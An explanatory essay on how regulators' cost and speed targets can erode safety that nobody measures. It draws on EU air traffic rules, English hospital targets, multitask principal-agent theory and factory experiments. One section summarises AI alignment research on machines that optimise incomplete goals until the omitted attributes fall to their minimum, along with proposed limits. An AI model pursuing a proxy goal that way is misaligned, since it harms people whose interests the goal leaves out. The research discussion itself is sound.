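# How regulators' measurable targets affect the safety they do not measure

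## What a regulatory target is, and why safety is often left out

A regulatory target is a value that an organisation must reach on some measure, such as cost, delay or the time taken to reach a decision, with consequences for missing or beating it. Governments and regulators use targets to steer electricity networks, hospitals, air traffic control, medicines agencies and other bodies whose daily work they cannot direct themselves. These organisations have to be safe as well as cheap and quick, but the published targets often cover only cost and speed. For instance, *Commission Decision of 21 February 2011 setting the European Union-wide performance targets* (2011) set targets for the length, delay and cost of flights through European airspace for 2012 to 2014, but none for their safety. Evidence is needed to establish whether such an omission does any harm.

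### The parts of a performance scheme

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) divides government by targets into three steps. Someone specifies the desired results in advance and in measurable form, someone monitors performance against them, and the measured performance then affects what happens to the organisation. A *performance scheme* is a published set of targets with all three steps in place.

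Setting a *target* means deciding which quantity to measure and what level of it to require, as Blunt (2015) explains for the English health service in *Fact or Fiction?*. English emergency departments, for example, had to deal with 95% of their patients within four hours. A *monitoring indicator* is a quantity that someone measures and reports without a required level. Safety was a monitoring indicator in the first European air traffic scheme. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 691/2010* (European Commission, 2010) required national authorities to monitor and publish the effectiveness of safety management, but let each state choose whether to set a target for it.

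A *safety floor* is a minimum safety requirement that no gain on another target can offset. For example, an air traffic controller may not reduce the minimum distance between aircraft to clear a queue, however bad the delays.

*Incentive strength* is the size of the reward or penalty for each unit of change in an indicator. A regulator that pays a firm £1 million for each minute it cuts from average delay has set an incentive ten times as strong as one that pays £100,000. The reward or penalty need not be money; Bevan and Hood list public praise and shame, the renewal of managers' contracts, larger budgets and lighter inspection. The strength can also vary along the scale. A hospital that improves from 80% to 90% on the four-hour measure still misses the 95% target, while one that improves from 94.9% to 95.1% meets it, although Blunt points out that there is no real difference between those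 two figures.

### Who sets the target, and for whom

An economic regulator often sets targets for a monopoly, such as an electricity network or an air traffic control provider. Customers cannot go elsewhere, so the regulator limits what the firm may charge and requires a certain level of service. A different agency often oversees the firm's safety.

Ministries also set targets for public services. From 2001 the English Department of Health gave every public health care organisation a yearly star rating, a single score based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers whose organisations scored poorly ran a higher risk of dismissal. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also assessed performance, but did not publish ratings to shame poor performers or tie the results directly to rewards or sanctions. Bevan and Hood treat the contrast as a natural experiment, or close to one, in the strength of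 incentives.

The third arrangement puts the regulator itself under a target. A legislature might give a medicines agency a fixed number of months to rule on a new drug, or a government might ask a nuclear regulator to license reactors faster. Deadlines are the more familiar case, but targets on regulators can also concern safety. *Union-wide performance targets for the key performance area of safety*, an article of a later European decision, required national supervisory authorities to reach at least a set grade of safety management by the end of 2019. Under the other two arrangements, a safety regulator can stand outside the scheme and object when a firm or hospital is under pressure to save time, but a deadline on the regulator puts that pressure on the organisation that judges safety.

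### Why safety is hard to measure

Output measures draw on many events. An air traffic control centre, for example, handles thousands of flights, each with a delay in minutes, so the monthly average is informative. Serious accidents are so rare that most organisations have none in most years, and a record of no accidents is much weaker evidence of safety than people tend to assume.

If each trial (a flight, an operation, a test) independently carries the same small chance *p* of an accident, the chance of *n* trials in a row without an accident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the accident rate is the value of *p* at which such a run has a 5% chance of happening, because any higher rate would make the run less likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so the upper bound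 is about 3/*n*.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, put the formula to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications at all. They recommend it for samples above 30. A surgeon with 300 clean operations has ruled out only complication rates above about 1%, which for a fatal complication is not much comfort. The same reasoning works for hours of operation in place of trials:

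| Accident rate to rule out | Clean experience needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 trials | 300 trials |
| 1 in 1,000 trials | 3,000 trials |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million hours (about 3,400 years for one machine) |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years for one machine) |

The last row is realistic. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. They think the number is sensible, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, but they argue that nobody can demonstrate it by testing. They also ask what an observer with no prior knowledge should believe after watching a system run for *t* hours without failure. That observer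 should expect an even chance of the next failure coming within another *t* hours. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must therefore have already watched a billion such hours, or have started with strong grounds for confidence from some other source.

The tests also have to resemble real use, or the clean record describes the wrong conditions. The faults that survive testing are the ones that rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they accept that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the concern shifts from the length of the test towards whether the test equipment can be trusted to recognise a failure. They still held that, for some systems,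 no testing before use could show that the requirements had been met.

A target for accidents would have to rely on counts that depend heavily on chance. An industry that expects one serious accident a year will have none in 37% of years. If safety deteriorates until it should expect one and a half a year, it will still have none in 22% of years. A regulator that paid bonuses for accident-free years would mostly be rewarding luck, and could easily pay one in a year when the industry had become considerably more dangerous.

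The obvious remedy is to count *near misses*, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as two aircraft passing too close. They are much more common than accidents, but most come to light only if somebody reports them, and that person is often the one who made the mistake. A fall in the count may therefore mean that people made fewer mistakes or that they reported fewer of them. European law reflects this difficulty in the term "just culture", which the European Commission defined as one where front-line staff are not punished for honest errors in line with their training, but gross negligence and wilful violations are not tolerated. The 2010 regulation made the reporting of just culture one of its three safety indicators, presumably because incident figures are of little use without it.

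Organisations do sometimes report against their own interest. Bevan and Hood describe a London hospital trust, St George's, which twice drew attention to bad runs in its heart and lung transplant programme and itself suspended the work before the government withdrew its status. They doubt that a scheme can rely on such conduct for long, because people who report honestly learn that they are worse off when others do not.

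A separate problem is that cutting maintenance or training saves a firm money at once, while the harm may take years to appear. By then, the managers may have moved on. Targets cover shorter periods. In the European air traffic scheme, each period lasted three to five years, according to the Commission slides *Commission Regulation on the Performance Scheme*.

For these reasons, officials understandably use other quantities. In its *Draft Commission Regulation laying down a performance scheme for air navigation services*, the European Commission asked for indicators that were specific and measurable and that allowed officials to allocate responsibility. Accident counts are poorly suited to that last purpose. Blunt similarly observes that the hospital targets that receive most attention concern processes, such as access to care, more than outcomes, such as deaths, because it is often unclear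 who is responsible for an outcome.

Some aspects of safety can be measured, though. Hospital infections are common, appear within days and can be confirmed by a laboratory, and Blunt associates English targets with very large reductions in them. He also notes that the targets of that period came with more money and practical support, so the reductions cannot be credited to the targets alone. Difficulty of measurement is a much weaker reason for leaving safety out of targets when the harm is frequent and appears quickly than when the feared event is a rare catastrophe.

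### The separate-rules defence

The main defence of leaving safety out is that safety already has its own binding rules, inspectors and penalties, so a performance scheme can focus on cost and speed. On this view, if the rules set a minimum standard and are enforced, a firm can save money only in ways that still meet it, and a safety target would add nothing. This argument applies even where safety can be measured.

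European air traffic law states this position clearly. The recitals to the 2010 regulation, which give the European Commission's reasons, call for a scheme that fully achieves and maintains required safety levels while allowing targets in other areas. In its 2011 decision, the Commission added that the European Aviation Safety Agency, which is responsible for common safety rules, had helped check the proposed targets for consistency with "the overriding safety objectives". Trade-offs between targets were allowed, but they had to take those objectives into account. The Commission also intended to use the first period to test its safety indicators before relying on them. Waiting was reasonable, since a target based on a bad safety indicator could do more harm than no target, for example by discouraging reports.

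The defence could fail in at least three places. One is that a minimum safety standard stops an organisation from falling below it, but doesn't stop a safer organisation from slipping towards it. Bevan and Hood describe how targets can encourage those who exceed them to let their performance decline towards the target, and a safety minimum could plausibly have the same effect once other targets reward savings. An organisation might then become less safe without breaking any rules. How much this matters depends on how high the minimum is.

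The separate safety rules also have to cover what keeps people safe. Because regulators cannot observe very low accident rates directly, these rules tend to prescribe good practice in design and management. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that there was little hard evidence of how much such practices improve the odds that software will be safe. Moving safety out of the targets and into separate rules therefore does not remove the difficulty of measuring it.

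Enforcement is the remaining weakness. Inspectors need time, staff and the freedom to say no, and a government that sets cost or speed targets for the safety regulator may be reducing all three. This doesn't refute the defence, but it means that separate rules are not enough, and somebody has to check whether inspectors still enforce them under pressure.

### What the evidence has to show

The first question is whether effort moves away from safety when other things have targets. The second is whether, if it does, the separate safety rules stop this before anyone is less safe. Even if a study finds that effort moves away from safety, the case for leaving safety out of the targets can still hold if inspectors catch the shortfall.

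Bevan and Hood point out that when reported figures show a target has been met, the people at the centre cannot tell whether all is well. The organisation may have neglected something nobody measured, which is known as *output distortion*. It may also have *gamed* the target, either by meeting the letter of it while defeating its purpose or by manipulating the data. Evidence of what happened has to come from somewhere other than the scheme's own results.

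Economic models can show which conditions would lead a rational manager to neglect safety, but not how often those conditions hold or how large the effect is. Experiments can isolate cause and effect because the researcher randomly assigns incentives to participants. However, the tasks are usually short and the stakes small, unlike the work of running a reactor.

Statistical comparisons of power plants or hospitals involve real stakes, but the organisations under a scheme may differ from those outside it in ways that also affect safety. Under the 3/*n* rule, a study that covers 300 plant-years without a serious accident rules out only accident rates above about 1% a year, so a finding of "no effect on accidents" may mean that the study was too small to detect one. Researchers often count near misses or unplanned shutdowns instead, although these have reporting problems.

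The history of a single scheme, such as the European one for air traffic, shows what officials wrote down and later changed, but not what would have happened without the scheme. Accident inquiries reveal more about how decisions were made, because investigators can use internal documents and sworn testimony. They can trace how a target came to outweigh a warning in one organisation. But inquiries are held only after accidents, so they leave out organisations that worked under the same targets and had no accident.

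## What economic theory predicts when output is measured and safety is not

Economists analyse targets with *principal-agent* models, in which a principal sets the rewards and an agent decides where to put its effort. The principal might be a ministry and the agent a hospital, or they might be a legislature and a medicines agency. In the more common models the agent has a single task, so the only danger is too little effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks. A reward can then also move effort from one task to another.

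One of their examples is a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking so they could drill the basic skills on the test. The dispute about regulatory targets is the same, with output in place of basic skills and safety in place of creative thinking.

### One agent, two tasks

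The agent chooses how much effort to put into output, *e*₁, and into safety, *e*₂. These efforts bring the principal a benefit *B*(*e*₁, *e*₂) and cost the agent *C*(*e*₁, *e*₂), net of any satisfaction the agent takes in the work. The principal cannot see effort and has no measure of safety. It sees only a measure of output, *x* = *e*₁ + ε, where ε is a random error with mean zero and variance σ². It pays the agent a fixed sum plus α for each unit of measured output, so α is the incentive strength. The random error makes the agent's pay uncertain, which an agent who dislikes risk counts as a cost of ½*r*α²σ², where *r* is the strength of that dislike.

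The agent adds effort to output until the burden of one more unit equals the bonus rate, α. Safety earns no pay, so the agent adds effort to it only until one more unit would be a burden on balance. Up to that point the agent does safety work willingly, out of professional pride or fear of an accident. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers would teach some higher thinking skills without a bonus for it, and their formula depends on this assumption. If the agent did no unpaid safety work to begin with, a bonus on output would have no safety work to displace.

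If the principal raises α and the agent puts one more unit of effort into output, safety effort changes by −*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂. Here *C*₁₂ is how much one more unit of output effort adds to the cost of the next unit of safety effort, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly that cost rises as the agent puts more effort into safety. Safety effort falls if *C*₁₂ is positive, meaning the tasks are substitutes, and rises if *C*₁₂ is negative, meaning they are complements.

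The principal wants the α that makes the combined gain of both parties, *B* − *C* − ½*r*α²σ², as large as possible. Each extra unit of output effort adds *B*₁ (the value of a unit of output effort to the principal), costs the agent α, and changes the value of safety by −*B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂. Each unit of bonus produces 1/(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂) units of output effort and adds *r*ασ² to the cost of risk. Setting the total change to zero and solving for α gives their formula:

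α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂·*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / [1 + *r*σ²·(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)]

The numerator is the value of more output effort, minus the value of the safety effort it displaces. The denominator makes the bonus smaller when the agent is averse to risk, when the measure of output is noisy, or when it takes a large bonus to get a little more effort. If safety is valuable enough and competes strongly enough with output, the numerator is negative, and the principal would do best to charge the agent for output, even though the principal wants that output. If the tasks are complements, the safety term is added instead of subtracted, and the best bonus is larger than it would be if only output mattered.

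In the model, once the bonus is in place, the risk of an accident affects the agent's choice of effort only if the loss falls on the agent, because that lowers the agent's own net cost of safety work. Defenders of output targets often say that safety is good business because an accident can ruin a company, but that argument holds only when the agent bears the loss. Losses that fall on the principal or the public make *B*₂ larger, which gives the principal a reason to choose a weaker bonus.

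### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration and not estimates for any industry. Let effort cost the agent ½(*e*₁² + *e*₂²) + *g*·*e*₁·*e*₂, and let the agent personally value each unit of output effort and of safety effort at 1. The number *g* sets how the tasks interact: they are substitutes if it is positive and complements if it is negative. With a bonus of *b* for each unit of output, the agent's best choice satisfies 1 + *b* = *e*₁ + *g*·*e*₂ and 1 = *e*₂ + *g*·*e*₁. The solution is

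*e*₁ = (1 + *b* − *g*)/(1 − *g*²) and *e*₂ = (1 − *g*(1 + *b*))/(1 − *g*²).

| How the tasks interact | Bonus on output | Output effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (*g* = 0.5) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| | 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Independent (*g* = 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Complements (*g* = −0.5) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| | 0.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

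The same bonus of 0.5 halves safety effort in one case, leaves it unchanged in another and raises it by a sixth in the third. The direction of the effect depends entirely on how the agent's two tasks interact.

Suppose next that the tasks are substitutes with *g* = 0.5, that the principal can measure output perfectly, and that it gains 1 from each unit of either effort. The formula then gives a best bonus of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A principal who cares equally about output and safety would knowingly accept losing half the safety effort. A principal who valued safety at 2 would pay no bonus, and one who valued it at 3 would charge the agent 0.5 for each unit of output. An economic regulator whose duties covered only cost and delay would value safety at zero and set a bonus of 1. Safety effort would then end, so the regulator would be relying completely on someone else's safety rules.

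In the example, those rules would set a minimum level of safety effort. If an inspector could see safety effort and enforce a minimum of 0.5, an agent with a bonus of 0.5 would put 1.25 into output and 0.5 into safety. The minimum keeps safety effort from falling to 0.33, but 0.5 is still less than the 0.67 the agent gave without a bonus.

### When the best reward is none

In many jobs the agent has a fixed amount of attention to divide between tasks and does not mind how it is divided. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that in this case even a small bonus for one task can ruin the result. Their example is a contractor remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy, attention to detail or good advice, and the job is worthless if these are missing altogether. With any bonus for punctuality, the contractor gives all their attention to punctuality. With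 fixed pay, the contractor is willing to work a certain amount and divide that time as the owner asks. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

Bonuses for finishing on time are common in commercial construction but unusual in home remodelling, where delays are common and disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that commercial buyers can specify and check quality, which would explain the difference. The same reasoning suggests that a regulator should keep a target for speed weak unless inspectors can check the safety of the work.

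Weak targets are one of several remedies in the paper. A principal can also restrict what the agent is allowed to do, and Holmstrom and Milgrom expect more such restrictions where performance is hard to measure. Safety floors are one example. Alternatively, the principal can split the job between two agents, with strong rewards for the one whose tasks are easy to measure and weak rewards for the other. A separate safety agency with no output targets looks much like the second agent. Giving that agency a deadline undoes the split, because it then has an easily measured task as well as one that nobody can measure well. The job cannot be split when output and safety depend on a single act. For example, when an air traffic controller decides how closely to space two aircraft, that decision determines both the delay and the risk.

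Strong rewards for output are also less dangerous when the person rewarded owns the business. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, in which franchisees typically keep at least 90% of any extra sales while the managers of company-owned restaurants get no explicit bonus. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant loses its future value, whereas a hired manager would leave that loss to the company. Ownership protects safety only partly, because the owner of a plant bears the loss of the plant in an accident but not the loss of the neighbours' houses.

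In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) concluded that firms should usually avoid strong financial incentives for their staff. He suggested that pressure for measurable results from exploration was probably one cause of BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. He argued that it is easier for an inspector to check whether a safety rule exists than how strictly people follow it. Repairing a backup system slightly late seems to carry little risk, so people under pressure postpone such repairs.

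He also described a problem that arises when the agent can raise measured output in a way that is useless to the principal, even if the principal can measure output without error. Suppose the agent can do real work and manipulate the figures, each unit of either adds 1 to measured output, and *e* units of either cost ½*e*². The principal gains 1 from each unit of real work and nothing from manipulation. A bonus of α per unit of measured output leads the agent to do α units of each, for a combined gain to principal and agent of α − α². This gain is greatest at a bonus of 0.5. A bonus of 1 would be best if manipulation were impossible, but here the cost of manipulation uses up the entire net gain from real work. Holmström's real example was the American bank Wells Fargo, where some managers met their sales goals by opening accounts that their customers had not asked for.

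### When the figures say the target was met

Bevan and Hood approached the same problem from the study of government. They sort a government's main goals by how well they can be measured. A few have good measures, which can be read like dials. More have imperfect measures, which can raise false alarms or miss real trouble and are useful mainly as prompts to investigate. The rest have no usable data. Government by targets treats the measured part as a stand-in for the whole, which Bevan and Hood compare to synecdoche.

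Different aspects of safety fall into different groups among these. Hospital infections have fairly good measures, near misses have imperfect ones, and there are hardly any usable data on the probability of a rare catastrophe. Adding a safety indicator to a performance scheme may therefore only move the problem, if managers attend to the infections or incidents being counted and neglect the risk of catastrophe. Bevan and Hood read Holmstrom and Milgrom's work as showing that neither a small set of good measures nor a larger set of poor ones removes serious distortion.

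Bevan and Hood name three effects from the history of Soviet planning. The *ratchet effect* arises when officials base next year's target on this year's result. A manager who does very well gets a harder target, and so has a reason to hold back. They quote a saying that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". The *threshold effect* arises when every organisation faces the same target. Weak performers improve and strong ones slip back, so results bunch around the required value. The third effect, *output distortion*, appeared in Soviet factories as the neglect of quality.

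The ratchet and threshold effects are hard to reduce together. Basing each organisation's target on its own past results weakens the threshold effect but strengthens the ratchet effect, and setting one target for all organisations does the reverse. The threshold effect can limit the harm to unmeasured safety, because an organisation that has already met its output target has no reason to cut safety further to produce more, whereas one paid for every additional unit still does.

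How much gaming occurs depends on people's motives as well as their opportunities. Bevan and Hood describe four types of people. "Saints" volunteer their own failures, while "honest triers" neither volunteer nor hide theirs. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the government's aims but game the targets when they have reason and opportunity. "Rational maniacs" reject those aims and falsify data to conceal what they are doing. Targets are fairly safe if most of the workforce are saints or honest triers and remain so.

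A government that does not know the mix of motives and sees that an organisation has met its target could be looking at any of four situations:

- The organisation is performing well throughout, including where nobody measures it.
- It is performing well where somebody measures it, at the expense of unacceptably poor performance elsewhere.
- It has met the letter of the target and defeated its purpose. English family doctors had a target to see patients within 48 hours, and a voter complained to the prime minister in 2005 that this often meant patients could not book any further ahead.
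- It has missed the target and concealed this by manipulating the data.

The reported figures are the same in every case, and only inspections, audits or other outside information can tell them apart.

*Goodhart's law* explains why a reliable indicator can stop working. In the 1980s the British government tried and failed to control inflation through targets for the money supply. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the more popular wording, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People change their behaviour when they know that somebody will use the data to control them. A regulator that rewarded a low count of near misses would also reward people for not reporting them, so Goodhart's law is a warning about hasty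 safety targets as much as about output targets.

### Pursuing a goal that leaves something out

The agent in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model limits its effort to a sensible level because working harder is more burdensome. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have asked what happens when an agent pursues an incomplete goal as far as it can. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the designers of AI systems to people who draft contracts, since both have to express what they want in a form that can guide another party's conduct, and both leave some of it out.

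Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world as a list of attributes, each with a lowest possible value. People want more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. A machine receives a goal that includes only some of the attributes and keeps changing the world to score higher on that goal. If the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. This is because if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the goal, and score higher, so the process would not yet have settled down.

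This does not necessarily make people worse off, since the gains could outweigh the losses. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that there is no limit to how badly off people can end up if two conditions hold. The first, *compactness*, means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. In their example, a website wants advertising revenue, good engagement, varied content and a healthy community, but gives its recommendation software only revenue and engagement as goals. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls.

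Neth objects to the compactness condition. The condition excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although an incomplete goal can plainly do harm in those cases too. It also fails to guarantee harm, because the lowest possible value of the omitted attribute may not be very low. His example uses happiness and beauty, but it works equally well for output *x* and safety *y*. Total value is *x* + *y*, neither can be negative, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best choice is about 3.32 of each. A machine that maximises *x* alone ends with 4.25 of output and no safety. Total value therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each.

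Neth proposes replacing compactness with a condition he calls *Actual Balance*. It holds if some attribute that the goal omits is now above its minimum, and any achievable state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than the present. Pursuing the incomplete goal must then eventually leave people worse off than they are today. Safety in aviation or nuclear power seems to meet the condition easily, because no saving would make up for abandoning safety altogether.

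But in a regulated industry the minimum is whatever the safety rules enforce. In Neth's example, output and *y* both start at 3, for a total of 6. If a rule keeps *y* at 1 or above, the machine raises output to 4.17 and the total falls to 5.17. If the rule keeps *y* at 2 or above, output reaches 4 and the total stays at 6, so there is no loss. The theorem therefore does not refute the separate-rules defence where the enforced minimum is high enough.

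The theorem also describes only where the process ends, not how fast it gets there. A firm with a modest bonus and a three-year target may move only slightly toward that endpoint. NeurIPS's summary of the paper's reviews, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), records a concern about how far the results apply to real settings. Several AI researchers have proposed limiting how hard a system pursues its goal, according to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). This is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to keep rewards weak.

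Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other remedies. One is to forbid the machine to change the omitted attributes. The other is to revise the goal at regular intervals, so that it always covers what matters most at the time, and to keep the machine slow enough for people to react. Governments already do something like this when they revise targets every few years. Neth replies that both remedies assume people can observe the omitted attributes, and that goals are usually incomplete because people cannot observe them. He prefers to stop the machine as soon as things get worse, but when accidents are rare, that signal also comes late.

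### Choosing managers who care more about safety

In the worked example, the agent's concern for safety was fixed at 1. Suppose the principal instead hires an agent who values safety effort at 1.25. With the tasks as substitutes and a bonus of 0.5 on output, this agent puts 1.17 into output and 0.67 into safety. The principal gets more output than from the original agent without a bonus, and no less safety effort.

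Two 2026 working papers, *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet) and *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet), develop this idea. They consider a manager who makes a single decision, how to divide a resource between two aims, so the job cannot be split between two people. In their main example, profit is measured well and social or environmental impact is measured badly, but the model is meant to be general, and output and safety fit it.

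The manager knows things the owner does not, such as which project would pay off this year. The owner wants strong rewards because they make the manager act on that knowledge. But strong rewards for the well-measured aim also draw resources away from the badly measured one. The owner can correct this by appointing a manager who personally favours the badly measured aim, and can then reward the well-measured aim even more strongly.

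The best manager values the aim with the lower ρσᵛ/σᵖ more than the owner does, where ρ is the correlation between measured and true results, σᵛ is how much the true return on resources varies, and σᵖ is how much the measured return varies. If this score is the same for both aims, the best manager shares the owner's preferences, even if both measures are poor.

An example shows the size of the correction. All the variations equal 1, as do the losses that the owner and the manager each bear when the decision departs from what they prefer. The correlation is 0.9 for output and 0.1 for safety. Under the best contract, a manager who agrees with the owner gives safety on average 13 percentage points less of the resource than the owner would like. The best manager favours giving safety 20 points more than the owner does. This manager also receives stronger output rewards, which offset that preference,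 so safety gets on average exactly the share the owner wanted.

The main limit of this idea for regulation is that the manager's bias restores the balance the owner prefers, so if the owner cares too little about public safety, there will be too little of it. The main model also assumes that the owner can observe what candidates care about, although Chaigneau and colleagues consider candidates who signal their preferences through costly acts such as charitable donations. Chaigneau and Sahuguet list cases in which the owner should appoint a manager who shares the owner's preferences, including when the manager has no private knowledge, when the measures are pure noise and when they reveal results perfectly.

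So far, the theory fits some familiar facts. Chaigneau and colleagues note that hospitals tie their chief executives' pay mainly to financial performance and less to quality, which makes sense if boards choose executives who already care about quality, but would also make sense if boards cared mostly about money. The theory also implies that better measurement of the neglected aim weakens the case for leaders who care about it. A ministry that introduced a new safety indicator might then appoint a less safety-minded chief executive, which would be a mistake if the indicator turned out to be poor.

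### What the models cannot settle

None of this work gives the size of the effect in any real industry. In the worked example with *g* = 0.5, a bonus of 0.5 cuts safety effort by half. With *g* = 0.1 the tasks are still substitutes, but the same bonus cuts safety effort by only about 6%. An inspectorate might reasonably ignore a 6% change, but nobody can tell from a company's accounts what *g* is. The models also cover only effort. Engineers and doctors would have to estimate how many accidents follow from a given loss of safety effort.

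Theory cannot determine whether output and safety are substitutes or complements in a given sector. They are substitutes when they compete for the same staff hours, or when an operator has to stop a machine to inspect it. They are complements when the care that prevents accidents also prevents breakdowns, which studies of nuclear plants suggest can happen. Both can be true of the same plant. Postponing one inspection raises this month's output, but routinely postponing inspections may lower output over several years by causing unplanned shutdowns. Whether a target harms safety could therefore depend on whether it covers a month or a decade, and on whether the manager expects to still be there when that period ends.

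## Experiments on paying for quantity and on auditing

Experiments can test the multitask model's predictions in real workplaces. Researchers can randomly assign a bonus for output and see whether the quality of work falls. They can also improve pollution or safety checks at randomly chosen firms, without changing the rewards for output, and see whether those firms take more care.

### A bonus for speed in Chinese factories

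Workers who know that someone is inspecting quality will protect it, so a fair test has to measure quality without their knowledge. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) hired inspectors who secretly checked everything that 126 workers produced during the experiment. The workers packed GPS attachments, assembled alarm devices or fitted parts into clocks at five factories in Fujian, China. Managers counted each worker's output but sampled no more than 5% of the goods for quality and didn't record who had made the faulty ones.

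Each worker did a few hours of normal work, then two rounds of six to eight hours. In one round, a letter offered a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, which the researchers set on average 24% above normal output. In one clock factory, for example, the bonus was 0.2 yuan for each unit above 700 an hour. In the other round, a letter only thanked the worker for working hard. Half of the workers, chosen at random, were offered the bonus in the first round, and the researchers compared each worker's results between the two rounds.

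Output was about 16% higher with the bonus than with the letter alone. The effect on quality depended on how the factory normally paid its workers. The defect rate here is the share of possible mistakes that a worker made.

| Usual pay | Round | Hours in which workers met the target | Defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | Normal work | 7.9% | 1.90% |
| | Letter only | 51.1% | 2.37% |
| | Bonus | 87.1% | 3.16% |
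| Piece rate | Normal work | 14.6% | 0.132% |
| | Letter only | 23.2% | 0.123% |
| | Bonus | 30.5% | 0.125% |

Hourly workers produced roughly 30% more with the bonus than with the letter alone, and their defect rate was a third higher.

Hong and colleagues report a larger effect for these workers, a 97% rise in defects compared with normal work. That figure is a coefficient of 0.972, with a standard error of 0.359, from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate. Workers made no mistakes in about a quarter of the hours recorded, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added 0.0000001 to every rate. On that scale, going from no mistakes to a 2% defect rate counts as a rise of about 12, so such a change in just 8% of hours could produce the whole coefficient. The researchers found the same pattern when they added other small numbers or used the defect rate itself, so the direction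 of the effect looks reliable. The simple average defect rate is a better guide to the effect's size, and it rose by two-thirds compared with normal work.

Output rose even after the defects were subtracted. That trade-off may be good for a maker of wall clocks, but it would be very bad for a company that inspects aircraft, because a single mistake there can do much more harm.

### When quality does not fall

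Among the piece-rate workers, the bonus raised output by only about 4% and had no detectable effect on defects. Hong and colleagues suggest that these workers were already close to their limit, since they were paid for every unit before the experiment began. Their model also implies that a worker on a piece rate has already moved some effort away from quality. If so, the bonus did little further harm to quality because the piece rate had already lowered it.

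This comparison is weaker than the one between rounds because the factories chose the pay schemes and the two groups did different jobs. The coefficient for defects among piece-rate workers was 0.312 with a standard error of 0.450, which is too imprecise to show that the bonus affected them less than it affected the others. The journal version, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018), reports that the loss of quality was statistically significant only for workers on an hourly wage, but this does not establish a difference between the groups. If the explanation is right, a new cost target would change behaviour most at a public body that had no previous reason to economise, and least at a company that already kept whatever it saved.

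Quality also seems to hold up when managers can see it. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hossain and List in one of the same factories, where a bonus for quantity did not lower quality on tasks where managers could see it. They also describe an experiment in which the *Journal of Public Economics* paid academics to deliver their reviews of submitted papers on time. The reviews arrived much faster, and the recommendations to the editor, who knew who had written them, were as good as before, but the anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter. In another study they cite, a company paid its workers for each car windscreen they installed but made them redo faulty installations at their own cost, so it in effect rewarded quality too.

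Paying for quantity sometimes improves quality. In *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015) sought to explain why experiments so often fail to find the neglect of quality that the standard model predicts. In their own experiments, workers on a piece rate did better work than workers on a flat wage. One explanation is that workers are unsure how closely an employer can check their work. An employer who could not check quality would be unwise to pay by the piece, so workers may take the offer of a piece rate as a sign that somebody is checking. Another possibility is gratitude. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment in which workers responded to a generous piece rate by improving quality, even though they earned nothing for doing so.

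If workers protect quality because they believe somebody is watching, they may stop once they learn nobody is. A regulated company that deals with the same inspectors for years will probably find out how much they notice. These studies still support using monitoring indicators. Hong and colleagues advise employers who cannot reward every part of a job to at least observe the unrewarded parts and perhaps publish the results. Their advice depends on honest observation, which is difficult to ensure when the firm being observed pays the observer.

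### Changing who pays the auditor

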